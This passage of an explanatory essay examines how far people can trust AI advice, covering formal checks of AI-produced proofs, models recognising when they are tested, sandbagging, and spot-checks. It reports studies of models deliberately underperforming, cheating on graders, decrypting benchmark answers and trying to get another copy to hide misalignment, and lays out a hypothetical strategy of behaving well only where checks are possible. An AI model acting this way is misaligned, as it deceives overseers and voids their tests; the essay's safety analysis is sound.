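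The other result concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Antipov (2026) notes in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that experiments at the largest particle accelerators support the theory's predictions. But nobody had shown that its equations define a consistent mathematical object. OpenAI's model proved that they do for the "pure" theory, without matter particles, in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest particle must have a mass above zero, is still open.

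OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists. The written version runs to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*), but the committee began with the Lean version. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the Lean version's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones. In another statement under the same title, on November 25, they wrote that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

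At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

An extreme example shows how such a gap can arise. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (*Formalization of QFT*, March 2026) proved in Lean that the free field, a much simpler theory than Yang–Mills in which particles never affect one another, satisfies a standard set of axioms for quantum field theories in four dimensions. If someone had stated the Yang–Mills problem only as "some theory satisfies these axioms", this proof would already have solved it.

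### What the check leaves to people

A false statement is less dangerous than a weak one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Xena's post gives a Lean version that omits the word "positive". Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false, and the kernel will reject any attempted proof. But if someone wrote that aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ for *some* positive numbers instead of for all, the statement would be true, since 1 + 1 is not 1, and Lean would accept a one-line proof under the heading "Fermat's Last Theorem".

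Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. The classification of finite simple groups takes 43.1 million lines of Lean, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Even so, Xena's post says its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked all those definitions carefully, and it considers the existence of a proof the best evidence for them. This is reasonable up to a point. The theorem says that a list of groups is complete, so it would be false if a wrong definition dropped a group from the list, but it would still be true if one added a spurious group.

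People also have to notice which claims the check covers. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never said the code proved more. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean checked one such space, while the accompanying papers claim infinitely many.

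One safeguard is to fix the question before anyone answers it. De Moura, in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes a tool called Comparator, in which one file states the theorem and leaves blanks that the solver may only fill in. This stops the solver from quietly changing the question, but whoever wrote the file may still have stated the wrong theorem.

Even when a formal proof has been checked, the written proof may need separate checking. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI translating a written argument into the proof checker Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, does not correspond to its Lean proof. The formal theorem is still proved, but someone who reads the written proof to learn why the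 theorem is true may be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

Lean cannot test whether a result matters. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that the Lean proof of another OpenAI result "doesn't give me any understanding". The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) goes further and rejects OpenAI's claim that the October 6 release advances mathematics at all. That seems too strong if it is meant to cover every paper, since researchers can build on a true theorem before they fully understand it. But the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) also treats understanding, along with correctness, as part of what the prizes reward.

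Lean also doesn't check who deserves credit. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* makes a similar complaint about a passage that closely resembles one in an uncited paper from 2016. Missing credit is unfair to the people who did the work, and it distorts the model's record. If people had already done much of the work, the success is weaker evidence of how the model will do on a problem where nobody has, much as a hint in the question weakens a rediscovery test.

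### Ordering advice by how people can check it

Little advice outside mathematics comes with a proof. Some of it people can test with a cheap and safe experiment, some only with a slow or dangerous one, and some they can only judge. To see how this affects the value of a record, suppose an adviser is right about a share q of new problems. Suppose also that a check passes every right answer and a share m of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

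(1 − q)m ÷ [q + (1 − q)m].

The values of m in this table are invented, but their order is plausible:

| Check | Example | Wrong answers that pass (m) | Accepted answers that are wrong, if q = 90% | The same, if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Is this conjecture true? | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.09% |
| Cheap, safe experiment | Will this glue hold these two plastics? | 1 in 20 | 0.6% | 31% |
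| Slow or dangerous experiment | Will this seal last 48 years? | 1 in 2 | 5% | 82% |
| Judgement only | Which economic plan is better? | 4 in 5 | 8% | 88% |

Replacing a terrible adviser with a good one lowers the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point with a proof checker, but from 88% to 8% with judgement alone. In the second case, the risk depends almost entirely on q, which a record on solved cases is supposed to estimate.

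With a good check, many failed attempts also cast little doubt on an answer that passes. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. If all but one had failed, the proof that Lean accepted would be just as good. Making many attempts is riskier with a weaker check. If an AI proposes 100 glues that all fail in the long run, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of passing a quick pull test, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. If the test passed only 1 bad glue in 10,000, that chance would be about 1%.

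Even when a test is easy to run, people have to extrapolate somewhat from the result, since a glue that holds on the workbench may fail in frost. For the seal, the buyer has to rely on substitutes such as oven tests. If the real test could kill someone, people need grounds for trust, such as a good record, before they run it.

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's Mark Chen discussed where AI helps research. According to OpenAI's summary, they thought AI could solve many lesser-known problems, especially where verification is strong, while frontier research still depended on human judgement. By autumn AI had settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but the answers to these problems could also be checked, so the point about verification has held up better than the rest.

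Those successes don't by themselves justify trusting the same system's advice on matters of judgement, which include much of the research on aligning more capable AI. The tasks differ, and a list of accepted proofs leaves out the attempts that the checker rejected. The same list could come from a system that is right nine times in ten or from one that is right once in ten thousand, and someone who can't check the advice needs to know how often the system is right.

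## Models that recognise when they are being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it, makes it less safe to assume that the model behaves the same in and out of tests. Many tests are easy to spot because exam questions, or requests to save an answer in a file called solution.py, look different from most of what users send.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) shows how large the problem could be. OpenAI researchers had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. For every kind of conventional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, but it gave that label to only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The misclassified conversations came mostly from users trying out the model or seeking help with schoolwork.

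Suppose a model distinguished tests from real conversations without being asked to, and behaved well only in conversations it classified as tests. In this worst case, about 95% of real conversations would fall outside the tested population, so even a perfect test record would leave the upper bound on the error rate at about 95%. How close real models come to this depends on whether they detect tests unprompted and whether doing so changes their behaviour.

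### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

The most direct way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it came from one. A model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to recognise a test without being prompted. But a model that answers correctly may still not recognise tests while it is working on them. The method also assumes that the model answers honestly.

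They can instead read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, usually with a second model that searches for remarks about being in a test. This captures only what the first model chose to write down. The UK AI Security Institute used both methods on three Claude models, and Anthropic published the results in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a system card is the safety report that accompanies a new model):

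| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked the test out of two conversations when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three models at recognising tests, but someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that it was the least aware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another language model, counts remarks about being tested but warns that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware.

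### EvalDetectBench

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) refined the method of asking. It collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including chats and coding sessions. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the user needed the output or wanted to see how the model would respond. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The paper measures detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

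The 12 models tested on EvalDetectBench scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which probably detect tests better, because each company's newest model in the group outscored its predecessors. GPT-5.2 did far better in the OpenAI study than on EvalDetectBench, perhaps because the real transcripts in the OpenAI study were all ChatGPT conversations. Nearly half of the real transcripts in EvalDetectBench are records of AI agents at work, mostly on code, and these can look more like tests.

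Li and colleagues also found two flaws in earlier measurements. The first is that results depend on which models produced the real conversations. When six models rated one another's transcripts, all six rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model appeared in the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, when it should have explained none. A benchmark that takes its real conversations mostly from Claude will therefore make models look better at detecting tests than one that takes them from GPT models, and mixing sources can change how the models rank.

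The other flaw is using the same question wordings for every model. Needham and colleagues did this in their influential 2025 benchmark, with five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model and found that a fixed set can understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, which is more than half the gap between the best and worst of their 12 models.

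The corrections don't account for dishonest answers. A model could give wrong answers to appear unaware that it is being tested, and nobody has yet tested whether any do.

### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity instead of its words. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the model's activity on one prompt from its activity on the other and averaged the differences across the pairs. The average is a direction in the space of possible activity, and a new prompt's score is how far the model's activity on that prompt lies along this direction.

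The study covered six open models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. In every one, the probe separated real chats from the questions of an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The probe's scores for how test-like each prompt was correlated only weakly with such signs in the answers. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and for four of the six, a random direction correlated at least as strongly.

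The direction is related to testing, because models generally talked about tests more when the researchers pushed their activity towards the "evaluator" side. It is less clear whether the models believed they were being tested. Benchmark questions differ from real chats in tone and subject, and a direction that tracked those differences would also separate the two.

To check whether probes detect recognition itself, researchers need to know whether a model took a particular conversation for a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it takes a prompt for a test, while rarely mentioning tests in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam and in 14.8% of its answers to real users' chats. The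 researchers then tried to predict when the sign would appear, using ten probes and two newer kinds of tool, all built without any information about the sign. None predicted it reliably. Probes that can distinguish tests from chats in general may therefore still fail to show whether a model recognised a given test.

### The assessment that Apollo Research declined to give

In January 2026 Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it was being tested. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, it declined to give a formal assessment because it did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time, and its testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's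 alignment.

Apollo could have reported a clean preliminary result, but it would have been weak evidence that the model was well aligned, because a badly aligned model that recognised the tests would also have behaved well in them.

The UK institute reported that the model never sabotaged safety research, but warned that evaluation awareness complicated this result. The model mentioned a test in only 2.3% of those interactions, so how much a model talks about testing depends heavily on the test. This low rate does not make the institute's result much more reliable than Apollo's, because the model could recognise nearly half of the simulations when asked.

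Figures for later models are higher. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the company used interpretability tools to look for cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The figures come from a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by cheema (2026), who complains that the company estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour.

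The complaint is fair. The 43% would include both a model that took more care because it suspected a test and one that concealed something. Donnelly and colleagues' results also give reason to be cautious about the exact figure, though Anthropic used different tools on a different model.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) emphasises that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are separate steps. A score is misleading only if the model acts on recognising the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

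Some models behave differently when researchers tell them they are being tested. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open models the same requests in English and five Indian languages, with different notes attached. A note announcing a formal AI safety evaluation raised refusals by 13.8 percentage points for harmful requests and 3.9 points for harmless ones. A note that the company logged responses to improve its service raised refusals of harmful requests by only 2.5 points.

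In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) ran a similar test using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Across a set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with flawed scoring, and peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, the traps made Fable 5.2 look more honest than it is. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

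Other researchers have found little effect. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary of *Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026), adding remarks about testing to the reasoning of open models, or removing them, changed the models' answers slightly at most. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions in tests for scheming, and removing that reasoning could increase them.

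These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers changed different things. Garg and colleagues changed what the model was told. A model can infer what the evaluators want from a note about a safety evaluation, so some of the extra refusals may come from that inference and not from any belief about being tested. Knecht and colleagues instead deleted the model's written remarks about testing. If a model can recognise a test without writing anything, it may still recognise the test after the deletion, and the experiment would then understate the effect. Neither experiment measures what happens when a model recognises a test without being told and doesn't mention it, which is the case that matters most for trusting a score.

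The kind of test probably matters too. Garg and colleagues cite a finding that models react more to safety tests than to capability tests. That makes sense, because a model that recognises a safety test can usually improve its score just by refusing, whereas recognising a mathematics exam doesn't help it solve the problems. In the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2 could identify both kinds of test almost perfectly when asked, but it reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

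Recognising a test can still change a model's capability score if the model finds a way to cheat or underperforms on purpose. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. In some cases Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### Making a test look like real use

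One remedy is to make tests more realistic, which Williams and colleagues do by replaying real conversations. They take a user's conversation with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. On all three of their measures of test awareness, the replays came within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

The replays also predicted behaviour after release better than conventional tests did. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But their predictions can still be badly wrong. They underestimated by a factor of about 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, mostly because the simulated environment differed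 from the real one.

A replay may also contain traces of the older model. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation, but the original model still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test.

The more basic limit is that replays contain only what users have already asked, so a problem that nobody has brought to a model can't appear in them. Williams and colleagues also point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

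### A problem that can't be a test

On familiar tasks, realistic tests can be hard for a model to distinguish from ordinary use. But if nobody has solved a problem, testers have no answer to grade against. A model that recognised a problem as unsolved could therefore rule out a known-answer test, however well the testers had disguised their tests.

Suppose a model meets 1,000 problems:

| | Familiar problem | Unprecedented problem |
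|---|---|---|
| Test | 10 | 0 |
| Real request | 980 | 10 |

If the disguise is perfect, a familiar problem has about a 1% chance of being a test (10 in 990), and an unprecedented problem is never a test. A model with aims of its own could work honestly on all 990 familiar problems and pursue those aims on the 10 unprecedented ones, without ever having to spot a test. Its test scores would be perfect, and any later check of its everyday work would confirm them. As in Goodman's puzzle about green and grue, the record would fit this model and an honest one equally well.

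Making tests more realistic doesn't stop this strategy. But the strategy works only if the model can tell that nobody knows the answer, which is hard. The question about three cubes that add up to 33 looks just like the one about 29, so the model has to know which problems people have solved, and its knowledge stops at its training cutoff. Testers can therefore use decoys that look unsolved to the model but whose answers they know, such as problems solved after the cutoff or unpublished results like the one Penadés's team put to Google's AI co-scientist.

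Truly unprecedented problems are rare, so a few decoys can greatly raise the chance that an unprecedented-looking problem is a test. Adding one decoy to the table would raise that chance from zero to 1 in 11, and adding ten would raise it to one half. Decoys would also show directly how the model behaves when it thinks nobody has the answer. But they are easiest to find for problems of modest size. If people want advice on something far larger than anything solved recently, a model might use scale to tell the decoys from the real problems.

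Some tests don't need an answer key either. Testers can set an impossible task and see whether the model admits failure or fakes a solution. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested when it got stuck and came to believe that the problem was impossible or its environment was broken. In one case it was supposed to use a database that nobody had set up, and in another it was supposed to prove a theorem that it believed was false. A model that mistook a real, unprecedented problem for a test in this way would behave as it does in tests, so the test results would still predict its behaviour. But testers can hardly rely on this, since a better-informed model might stop making the mistake.

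People can also check the answers to some unsolved problems, as they did with the local smoothing conjecture, so a model that was dishonest only on unsolved problems would get caught in mathematics. It would be less likely to get caught if it were dishonest only when nobody could check its answer, even later. The argument therefore applies only to problems whose answers people can judge but not check.

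### What the model would have to want

The strategy also requires the model to have a goal its testers would object to, aim to pass their tests, and keep to the same plan across thousands of separate conversations. Evidence that models recognise tests doesn't establish any of this, because a model that already behaves well can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In its written principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, Anthropic tells the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model that did so could recognise every test and every unprecedented problem without making its record any less reliable. But good behaviour on familiar problems can't show that a model will behave this consistently on unprecedented ones.

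A weaker version of the argument requires no hidden aims and no awareness of tests. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that a grader approves. This rewards correct answers when the grader can check them, but may reward answers that only sound correct when it can't. A model trained this way could be careful on checkable problems and merely persuasive on the rest. This is an ordinary distribution shift, and it seems the more likely danger because it requires far fewer assumptions about the model. Decoys would help less against it because their answers can be checked, so the model might handle them as carefully as any other checkable problem.

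The experiments on awareness described above varied how much a prompt looked like a test, or what the model wrote about it, but not whether anyone had solved the problem. Researchers could start by giving unsolved problems to Donnelly and colleagues' model and seeing whether the section sign becomes rarer. They could also compare how honestly a model reports its failures on problems solved shortly before its cutoff and shortly after it. The two sets would need to be equally difficult, because a model that is stuck may cut corners whether or not it thinks anyone knows the answer.

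## Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability in an evaluation. A model that recognises a test could sandbag, and it could have a reason to whenever a high score leads to something it would avoid, such as retraining or a delayed release. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and two partners, notes that developers decide how many safeguards a model needs partly by testing it for dangerous capabilities. A model that hid such a capability could be released to the public with too few safeguards.

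### Other reasons for a low score

Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions in a chemistry test correctly. It may not know enough chemistry to do better. Or it may have refused some questions because they sounded dangerous, or the testers may have written confusing instructions or given it too little time to reason. Testers can easily find open refusals in the transcript, and clearer instructions should raise a score that confusing ones had lowered.

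Software around a model can also lower its score, even when the model is able to do the task and isn't underperforming on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that they are the same model, but that Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) writes that those safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

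To establish that a model is sandbagging, testers need to show that it does better on the same questions once it has no reason to do badly. Taylor and colleagues created this situation artificially by training models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The password gave no help with the questions, and the score had to rise by at least 10 percentage points when it was present. Together, these conditions ruled out lost ability as the explanation for the low scores.

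Outside such experiments there is no password, and *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to see because it can only be judged against a model's true capability, which may be unknown. The researchers therefore compared the same model's performance under two prompts. One contained only a data-analysis task. The other added a note presenting the task as part of an invented test for dangerous capabilities and warning that models scoring too high would undergo a procedure that significantly affects their capabilities. A model that does worse with the note is willing to sandbag, though this doesn't show that it did so on any real test.

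### Do models do it unprompted?

Current research on sandbagging began with van der Weij and colleagues (2024). According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, but gave the correct answers under control instructions. This showed that a model can underperform selectively, though in this case it was following instructions.

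Later experiments gave models a reason to underperform instead of ordering them to. In one that *Lessons from a Chimp* also describes, researchers told a model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematical research, and that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. Apollo also found that the goals in a prompt strongly influenced how deceptive the model was. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about the consequences of a test can be enough to make a model sandbag, even without any training in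 deception.

In all of these experiments, the testers supplied the goal or the threat. The results are good evidence that models respond to an incentive to do badly, but not of how often they sandbag when nobody mentions one. Whether testers mention an incentive may matter less as models learn more about the world, because a model could know without being told that real tests of dangerous capabilities have consequences.

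Results for some newer models look better. In April 2026 OpenAI published Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5.5, which answered 99.6% of questions correctly even when it had an incentive to score below 50%. But in 52% of the samples with that incentive, the model remarked that someone might be testing its alignment. It may have scored well because it had no inclination to sandbag, or because it realised that the testers were watching for sandbagging.

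GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that summer, was harder to interpret. The news site Forkast reports that the model tried to game one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, but in about 70% of these samples it was completely wrong about what the test measured. A model that guesses wrong might behave well or badly by accident, so its score would be weak evidence of its intentions. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with.

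METR (2026), another outside evaluator, wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had reported incidents that included attempts to have another copy of the model conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR reasoned that if such incidents suddenly stopped, someone would need to find out why. METR thinks that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a conventional test before release doesn't provide.

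Evaluators can also test for sabotage directly by giving a model an opportunity to commit it and watching whether it does. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes one test of Google's Gemini 3 models. The model reviews a series of code changes, one of which upgrades the system that detects scheming. If the model had a tendency to protect models like itself, it could find an excuse to reverse the upgrade.

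Passing tests like this is evidence against a strong, general tendency to sabotage safety work, because the tests give the model both a motive and an opportunity to do so. It is weaker evidence about situations very different from the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the lack of observed failures in its own alignment results does not establish reliability in other settings.

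### What high and low scores can show

A high score is hard to fake. If nobody leaked the answers and there were too many questions for lucky guessing, a model that solved 95 of 100 problems had the ability to solve those 95. The score doesn't prove that the model will use that ability where no one can check. A model can easily score low on purpose, so a low score shows only that it can do at least that well.

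People who fear a model's abilities need to know the most it can do, which a test score can't establish. Those who want its advice may already have an impressive score, but they need to know how much of the ability behind it the model will apply to their question. If nobody has solved the problem, they have no score on it to compare with the earlier one.

thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that a model would find it very hard to disguise large-scale sandbagging across so many different tests with established baselines, unless it were much smarter. This is persuasive for broad skills such as programming, because the model would have to look equally weak in every related test and then keep underperforming with millions of users. It is less persuasive for a narrow skill that few people test, and there are no baselines for problems that nobody has solved.

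Testers in Taylor and colleagues' study could not reliably tell sandbagging models from harmless ones. But when they trained the models on a single correct demonstration of the test task, every sandbagging model returned to full performance. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to underperform until given a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

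Training on demonstrations of other tasks, where the models were not sandbagging, didn't work. That is bad news for people with a novel problem, because nobody can write a correct demonstration without knowing the answer. They could train the model on the nearest solved problems and hope that the effect carries over, but they would be extrapolating again.

### Scoring below chance

Psychologists have long had to assess people who may be faking a memory problem or a brain injury. One of their methods uses multiple-choice questions. Someone who doesn't know the answers and guesses should score near chance. To score well below chance, a person has to know the right answers and avoid them.

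Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions with four options each and gets 12 right. A guesser would get 25 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3,

so 12 is three standard deviations too low. The exact chance that a guesser scores 12 or less is about 0.1%. If the model avoided every answer it knew and guessed the rest, its score also gives an estimate of how many it knew. With K known answers, it would expect to get (100 − K)/4 right, and for 12 correct answers K is 52. A model that appears to know less than nothing about the subject may know more than half of it.

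This reasoning assumes that a model that doesn't know the answers will guess at random. But if the questions are badly written, with popular misconceptions among the wrong options, an honest but misinformed model could also score below chance. Testers should therefore check that other models, or people who know little about the subject, score near 25 on the same questions.

A score of 25 or more also doesn't rule out faking. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), an April study of whether the method works on language models, notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who are faking, so clinicians usually combine several tests.

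Cacioli told three small language models to underperform deliberately on graduate-level questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so random guessing would score 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it by favouring certain positions in the list of options, choosing E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%.

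The test missed this because choosing by position is unrelated to which answer is right. If correct answers are spread evenly over ten positions, a model that always chose E would score 10%, the same as random guessing. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, Llama even scored about 33 percentage points higher when told to underperform than when told to answer normally.

Some of the models could avoid right answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the option they thought least likely to be correct, Qwen's score fell to 2.4% in economics and Phi's to 3.0%. The below-chance test would have caught both, but whether it works depends on how a model underperforms, which testers can't choose.

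In a second April study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli moved every option to a new position to test whether the questions themselves had made E and F attractive. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the move and 49.9% after it. With the reordered options, it got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall when it was trying to do well.

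The pattern was stronger in Llama's overall use of each letter than in its answers to individual questions. It kept the same letter on only 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for showing a fixed habit. Cacioli suggests that testers look for sudden changes in how often a model uses each letter. So far the evidence comes from one small model following a blunt instruction, and nobody knows how often the method would wrongly flag a model that isn't underperforming on purpose.

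### Mixing checks into real work

People who use an adviser every day don't have to rely on a separate test. They can check some of its ordinary work without saying which. Suppose an adviser gives bad advice in 5% of cases and can't tell which cases its users will check. The chance that 60 checks all miss the bad advice is

0.95^60 ≈ 4.6%,

so the users catch at least one bad answer with a probability of about 95%. This is the arithmetic of the clean record again. If all 60 checks are clean, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of bad advice.

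The result changes if the adviser can recognise checks, as some models recognise tests. Suppose it always gives good advice when it recognises a check and bad advice in 5% of other cases:

| Checks the adviser recognises | Chance that 60 checks catch any bad advice | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 59 |
| Half | 78% | 119 |
| 90% | 26% | 598 |
| All | 0% | No number is enough |

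The same figures apply if the adviser recognises none of the checks, but users overlook some of its bad advice. A user who notices only half of the bad advice is in the same position as one whose adviser recognises half the checks. Users can also overlook honest mistakes, and catching a bad answer doesn't prove that the adviser gave it on purpose.

These checks work best when the bad advice is spread over many cases. In a report on the risks from its own models, Anthropic (2025) lists "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research as one pathway to catastrophic harm and targeted sabotage as another. If an adviser sabotages only one answer in 1,000, a random sample of 60 answers has a 6% chance of including a sabotaged one. Users could instead check every answer with large consequences, which would take more work but wouldn't depend on chance.

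If users choose which answers to check at random after an adviser has answered, it can't tell from a question whether its answer will be checked. But it may still be able to tell which questions have answers that anyone could check. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are bad and 200 are on problems where nobody can judge the answer. If the bad answers are spread evenly, about 40 are among the 800 that people can check, and a random check of 60 of those will probably find at least one. If all 50 are among the other 200, users could check all 800 and find nothing wrong.

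## AI advice on aligning more capable AI

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One leading proposal for aligning systems far more capable than people is to have AI do more and more of this research. Relying on its advice would raise several of the earlier difficulties at once. Nobody has aligned a system that capable, people may be unable to judge whether the advice is right, and a mistake could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

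In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that relying on AI advice to align more capable AI could go badly wrong even if no AI tried to deceive anyone. They set aside deliberate sabotage, including sandbagging on safety research, and expect that AI systems with no hidden aims would still produce convincing research with serious errors that nobody notices.

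### Using each model to assess the next

The plan starts with an AI agent that people have confirmed is not scheming, that is, not pursuing a hidden objective. Copies of this agent and human researchers study how to align its successor. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps to assess the next model. People do less of the work each time the process repeats.

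Small risks add up over such a chain. If each assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row were right would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. The real chances wouldn't be independent, because one wrong assessment would put a misaligned model among the researchers who produce the next assessment.

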